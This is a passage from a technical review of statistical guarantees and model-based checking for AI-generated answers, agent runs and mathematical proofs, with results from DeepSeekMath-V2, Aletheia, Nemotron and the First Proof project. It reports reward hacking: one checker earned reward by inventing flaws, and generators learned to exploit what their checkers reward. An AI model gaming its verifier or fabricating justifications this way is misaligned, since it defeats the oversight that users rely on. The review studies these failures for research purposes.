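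The algorithm kept nearly all of the benefit of strong checking with about half as many strong checks. It saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 when everything was strongly checked. Scores from the weaker checks were also less decisive on these problems, with an average distance from 0.5 of 0.36 (the maximum is 0.5), compared with 0.47 on the easiest problems.

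### Evidence as the payoff of a bet

The other two methods use *e-values*, which measure evidence against a claim as the payoff of a bet. Suppose a gambler stakes $1 against the claim "this answer is wrong". The bet never returns less than zero, and if the claim is true, it returns at most $1 on average. So if the claim is true, the bet returns $20 or more at most one time in 20, because otherwise the average would exceed $1. A large payoff is therefore evidence that the claim is false.

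The likelihood ratio of a verdict is an e-value. In the standard case, the answer check passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4 for a pass and 0.25 for a rejection. For a wrong answer, the average ratio is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

A gambler can also bet the whole payoff on the next check. If the claim is true, the chance that the gambler's total ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however many checks there are (*Ville's inequality*). So the user can look at the evidence after every step and stop at any time. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each extra look is another chance of a false result. In the standard case, passing both checks pays about 13, which is less than the 20 needed for α = 5%.

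An e-value of 20 does not mean the answer is 95% likely to be correct, because it does not account for the base rate.

### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

*E-valuator* monitors an AI agent during a task of many steps and flags runs that are likely to end in a wrong answer. After each step, it measures the evidence against the claim that the run will succeed by computing the likelihood ratio of all the checker's scores so far, for failing runs against successful ones.

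The exact ratio is unknown, so *E-valuator* estimates it from labelled runs. With an estimated ratio, the average payoff may exceed 1, and a cut-off of 1/α is then no longer safe. The method therefore takes a separate set of successful runs, records the highest payoff each one reached at any step, and sets the cut-off high enough that few of them would have crossed it.

*E-valuator* is guaranteed to flag no more than a chosen share of successful runs, at any step. The guarantee holds for any checker, however bad, and however the scores within a run depend on each other. But new runs have to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and there have to be enough labelled runs. With the paper's settings, a 10% limit on false alarms needs at least 49 labelled successful runs, and a 1% limit needs at least 765. With fewer, the method never flags anything.

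The method kept false alarms below the limit on all six question sets tested. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, it flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones when the limit was 40%. Setting a safe cut-off directly on the checker's scores flagged only 36% of failing runs and 12% of successful ones. The likelihood ratio therefore caught more failures within the limit, but few users would accept losing 31% of their successful runs.

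On a set of maths problems, stopping flagged runs early saved only 16% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. The guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures, so a run without a flag isn't certified as correct. According to the paper, swapping the two hypotheses would limit missed failures instead.

### Limiting wrong acceptances when the generator adapts

A generator that sees its checker's scores can learn what the checker rewards. A cut-off set on ordinary answers then lets through too many wrong ones, as it does with the selected answers described earlier. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a stopping rule for this situation. The rule needs complete past runs of the same loop, with every proposal labelled by a strong check, so that the labelled cases already include the effects of the generator adapting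 to the scores.

For each new proposal, the rule bets against the claim "this proposal is wrong":

1. It mixes the proposal's recent scores with those of the wrong proposals from the same round of past runs. With 99 of these, there are 100 places where the new one could be.
2. It spreads a stake of 1 over the 100 places, putting more on scores that look typical of correct proposals.
3. The payoff is 100 times the stake on the new proposal's place.

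If the new proposal is wrong, it is another draw from the same group, so no way of spreading the stake can return more than 1 on average. This holds even if the rule's estimate of what correct proposals look like is poor. A poor estimate only makes large returns rarer.

The rule must also account for many attempts. Splitting a 10% error limit equally across 50 rounds raises the payoff each proposal needs from 10 to 500, but 100 past runs can't produce a payoff above 101. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to find how far they can lower the requirement while still guaranteeing that error stays within the limit.

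The result limits the share of accepted proposals that are wrong, averaged over runs, no matter how the generator adapts within a run. If the loop stops at its first accepted proposal, this average is the chance that a run ends with a wrong acceptance. Runs that accept nothing count as having no errors, which can make the limit look stricter than it is. For example, if 5% of runs end with a wrong acceptance and only 20% accept anything, a quarter of the accepted proposals are wrong. The user should therefore also record how many runs accept a proposal.

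Hegazy and colleagues first tested the rule in a simulation where the checker gradually began to reward the wrong target. With a 10% limit, the average error was 8.2%. They then applied the rule to protein design. Two generators each produced 300 runs of 30 rounds, guided by a fast program that predicts whether a design will fold correctly. AlphaFold 3, a more accurate but slower predictor, served as the strong check. With looser limits, the rule returned more designs and made more errors. The error rate changed little with the number of designs the user wanted. But AlphaFold 3 is itself a model, so these results don't show how many designs would fold correctly in a laboratory.

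### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What it limits | What it allows | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off tested on labelled answers | Share of wrong answers accepted | Any checker | New answers like the labelled ones |
| Selective Strong Verification | Share of wrong answers accepted and of correct ones rejected, averaged over time | Changes in the problems, generator or checker | Continuing strong checks and many cases |
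| *E-valuator* | Share of successful runs flagged | Any dependence between steps in a run | New runs like the labelled ones |
| Hegazy and colleagues' rule | Average share of accepted proposals that are wrong | A generator that adapts to its checker during a run | Past runs of the same loop, on similar problems |

Only Selective Strong Verification keeps its guarantee when the problems change, because it continues to run strong checks. Even then, the average error rate can hide a recent rise in errors. If the system accepted 4% of its first 10,000 wrong answers and 15% of the next 1,000, its average would still be 5%. Users can detect such a change by also calculating the error rate for recent cases alone.

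The other methods can fail without warning if users start to ask harder questions or the developer replaces the generator. Hegazy and colleagues' rule allows for adaptation within a run, but not for a new generator that adapts differently from the one in the labelled runs. The main protection is to audit a random sample of accepted answers. With 500 audits a month, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% would raise the expected number of errors found from 5 to 15, which is usually enough to notice.

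These guarantees describe averages, so none of them gives the probability that a particular answer is correct. The averages can also hide the differences between types of problem discussed earlier. If a fifth of the wrong answers are to unusual problems, a system that accepts 5% of wrong answers overall may accept 21% of those to unusual problems and 1% of those to routine ones. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because their rule uses only the score, not the question. A user who needs to accept at most 1% of wrong answers for each of five types of problem has to test each type separately, which takes about 1,500 wrong answers instead of 300.

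## Model-checked mathematical proofs read by experts

Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language are a good test of what repeated checking can achieve, because they often have no final answer to compare, one wrong step can invalidate them, and mathematicians can provide the strong check. Since 2025, developers have built systems that write proofs, check them many times and revise them until every check passes. Nearly all the proofs that passed were correct on competition problems, but most were wrong on open research problems in late 2025. Results from later in 2026 are much better.

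### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its second checker

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model both to write proofs and to check them. The training had four parts:

1. **A checker.** Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The checker learned to list a proof's flaws and then give a score, and it earned more the closer its score was to the experts' score.
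2. **A second checker.** Experts graded the first checker's reports on whether the flaws were real and justified the score. The second checker learned to predict those grades.
3. **A stricter reward for the first checker.** The researchers multiplied its reward by the second checker's grade, so the right score with an invented flaw now earned little.
4. **A generator.** It learned to write proofs that the checker scored highly, and to assess its own proofs accurately.

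The second checker addresses a problem described earlier, where about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections gave a wrong or incomplete reason. Before Shao and colleagues added it, their first checker could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving a low score and making up the flaw. With it, the average quality of the first checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, making them more useful for repairing proofs, but the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second checker also measured the quality of the reports, so part of the gain may come from the first checker learning what the second one rewards.

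The self-assessment made up 24% of the generator's reward. Without this training, a generator that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to rate it correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. Under the new reward, a generator that wrote a worthless proof could still receive up to 0.24 if it rated it worthless, but received nothing if it rated it perfect.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for experts to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. They ran the checker many times on each proof and had the second checker examine every report of a flaw. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest score the proof received, they used that score as the label. If no run found a confirmed flaw, they labelled the proof correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts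 entirely.

If every run misses a flaw, the flawed proof becomes an example of a good proof, and the next checker may learn to miss the same flaw. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It revises the best ones to address the reported flaws, for up to 16 rounds, and stops when a proof passes all 64 checks. If each check had an independent 90% chance of missing a flaw, a wrong proof would pass all 64 only about once in 850 attempts. The main danger is therefore a type of flaw that the model consistently misses, which is a real possibility because the same model writes and checks the proofs.

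Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs from three competitions:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam, and the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues don't give a false acceptance rate. They say the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model typically found the real flaws in its proofs. Even if all 20 correct proofs passed and no wrong one did, the true share of wrong proofs among those that pass could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

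*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review (2026)* also separates proposing errors from confirming them. It uses the method to filter out invalid proofs before experts read them, while losing few valid ones.

### Accepting a proof after several passes in a row

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got similar results from existing models without any training. The model writes a solution, tries to improve it, and checks it step by step. It lists the problems it finds as either critical errors or gaps in the justification. The model can review this list to remove false alarms before revising the solution and checking it again. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five, and stops if serious problems keep appearing.

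The checker's prompt includes an instruction not to correct errors or fill gaps. This guards against the failure that Naik and colleagues saw, where a checker repairs a proof and then accepts it.

The pipeline solved 5 of the 6 problems from IMO 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the same models wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked the best, they earned between 21% and 38% of the points. MathArena, an outside group, later tested the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition, where the pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

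Huang and Yang describe the checker's errors but don't quantify them. In their experience, it seldom missed critical errors, and running it a few more times would very likely catch any it did miss. It sometimes flagged steps that a mathematician would consider obvious.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) measured these errors in a later system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Three versions of the model write the proofs: the general release, one trained by reinforcement learning (RL) and one trained on worked examples (SFT). The RL and SFT versions each check every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 checks. Otherwise, the system revises the most promising proofs for up to eight rounds.

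The next table compares this rule with others on 300 proofs from a 30-problem test set. About 41% of the proofs are correct. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the measured rates.

| Checker and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 2.4 |
| RL version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 2.9 |
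| SFT version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 6.8 |
| RL and SFT versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 17 |
| RL and SFT versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 2.4 |
| RL and SFT versions, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 2.7 |

Allowing just two objections reduces the ratio from 17 to 2.4, so nearly all of this panel's value comes from requiring unanimity. The strict rule rejects four out of five correct proofs, but a false rejection does little harm because the system keeps the proof and can revise it or submit it later, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof. The RL version also rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the SFT version had accepted, so training the same base model in two ways made the errors at least partly different.

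Of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 checks, 23 were correct and one had only a small formal slip. The last was worthless because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and claimed an optimum that a counterexample disproves. It also passed eight more checks by the general release, so no stricter rule using these checks would have caught it.

In this test, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 together decided which proofs were correct. They caught the worthless proof, but they can also score proofs too high. At IMO 2026, official graders gave the system's proofs 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system's own checks and the three outside models had both given them about 32. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave too many points to proofs that earned one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot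 that the models share.

The unanimous rule seems to have worked at IMO 2026. The searches on problems 3 and 6 ran until the time limit, which suggests that no proof of either passed all 16 checks and that the system submitted its highest-ranked attempts instead. Its proofs for the other four problems all received full marks. The search on problem 6 continued after the competition and found a better proof. The system did not accept that one either, and human graders gave it 4 points out of 7.

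### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Unlike competition problems, research problems may lack known solutions and carefully worded questions. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tested Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, they gave it all 700 problems that an online database then listed as open. Aletheia writes, checks and revises its proofs in ordinary language. Mathematicians then read the answers that passed its check.

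| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's check | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

Of the graded answers, 31.5% were technically correct, but only 6.5% answered the question Erdős meant to ask. In the other 50 correct proofs, Aletheia had solved a different, often trivial problem, usually because a term or convention was ambiguous. The database explains its conventions, but the researchers had not given Aletheia those explanations. In other cases, the database or Erdős's own paper had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy.

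Nine of the 13 answers were to problems already solved in the literature. The other four appear to be new, though Feng and colleagues judge that none is substantial enough for a research paper.

The human verdicts were also imperfect. Most first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant area, and they worked quickly to narrow down the candidates. On one proof, four mathematicians accepted a step that appealed to "standard comparison theorems", while a fifth considered it too vague. They still disagreed after discussing it.

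These figures put an upper limit on how informative Aletheia's check was. If it rejected no correct proofs, then 63 problems had technically correct answers and about 625 did not, and 137 of those 625 (22%) passed. The likelihood ratio of a pass would then be about 4.6, close to that of the answer check in the standard case. If Aletheia rejected some correct proofs, the ratio was lower.

### First Proof

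The 2025 results on Erdős problems are no longer a good guide to what current systems can do. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research (2026)* reports that in the first round, in February 2026, a majority of expert assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions, and experts judged about five solutions by an internal OpenAI model to be correct. *RMA (2026)* adds that Aletheia released no solutions to the other four problems. A majority of assessors therefore accepted each solution that Aletheia released.

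Other participants were less selective. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Some of the wrong proofs contained a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

The second round had formal grading. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten new problems and had two or three specialists read each of the 39 solutions. At least one system solved seven of the problems, with solutions that needed at most minor revisions.

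The wrong solutions often worked through routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some relied on "standard arguments" for a key claim, or on papers that did not contain the result. A checker that gives every step equal attention could approve most of such a proof and miss the one gap that matters. It would do better to find the hardest step first and ask for a full justification there. Another wrong solution was an attempt to prove the opposite of the true answer, and most of its length went to verifying a condition it didn't need.

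The third round took place in October 2026. Thirty expert reviewers graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. According to First Proof (2026), wrong answers could now score below zero, to encourage systems to leave blank any problem they could not solve. The counts below are from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery (2026)*, and the list of models is from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

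| System | Models it uses | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and models from three companies in all | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself, with one prompt | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous round. ProofCouncil did better than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for the model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using different models and how much from extra computation. A larger system doesn't always improve on the model it uses. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than the model alone.

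Siege left five problems blank, and three of its five submitted solutions were correct. Its decision to submit was therefore only a moderately reliable sign that a solution was correct, though an estimate from five cases is very rough.

### A much larger release in October 2026

OpenAI published 372 results in the same month, after giving its model about 4,000 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

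Less than 1% of the results were withdrawn, but mathematicians can't have read most of the proofs closely in four days. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results, which rules out errors in those proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders can't calculate how often its checks accepted or rejected wrong proofs.

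### Why fewer passes were right on the Erdős problems

The next table brings together the results that show how many accepted or submitted proofs were correct.

| Test | Who judged the proofs | Accepted or submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, olympiad-level problems | Three other models | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| Nemotron, IMO 2026, apparent unanimous passes | Official graders | 4 | 4 |
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | Mathematicians | 200 | 63 (32%) |
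| Aletheia, Erdős problems, intended question | Mathematicians | 200 | 13 (6.5%) |
| Aletheia, First Proof, February 2026 | Mathematicians, by majority | 6 | 6 |
| Siege, First Proof, October 2026 | Expert reviewers | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, First Proof, October 2026 | Expert reviewers | 10 | 7 |

The share of passing answers that are correct is not always low on research problems. Aletheia's six out of six on First Proof is compatible with a true share as low as 61%, but even that is well above its 32% on the Erdős problems. First Proof used problems with short known proofs, while the Erdős set included everything still marked open, so the base rate of correct answers was probably much higher in First Proof.

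By a rough calculation, if Nemotron's unanimous rule, with its ratio of 17, had checked the Erdős answers at a base rate of 9%, about 62% of the passes would have been technically correct. If Aletheia's check, with a ratio of at most 4.6, had checked Nemotron's 300 proofs, up to 76% of the passes would have been technically correct. Neither change alone brings the share down from 92% to 32%, so both the lower base rate and the weaker check seem to have contributed. The ratios come from very different problems, and each would probably change on the other set.

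The competition results include direct evidence of shared errors. One worthless proof passed all 24 checks, and two sets of models overrated the same two IMO proofs. Aletheia's generator and checker both run on Gemini Deep Think, so shared errors may also explain many of its 137 flawed passes, but Feng and colleagues don't measure this.

The evidence is clearest for misread or badly stated questions, which account for 50 of the 63 technically correct proofs on the Erdős problems. Checking the proof further can't fix this, because the proof is valid. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* first checks whether the proof addresses the assigned problem, then runs the main check. On the Erdős problems, that first check would also need the database's definitions. It still would not catch the mistake in Erdős problem 75, which the database copied accurately from Erdős's own paper.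 Feng and colleagues discovered that mistake only after consulting outside experts.
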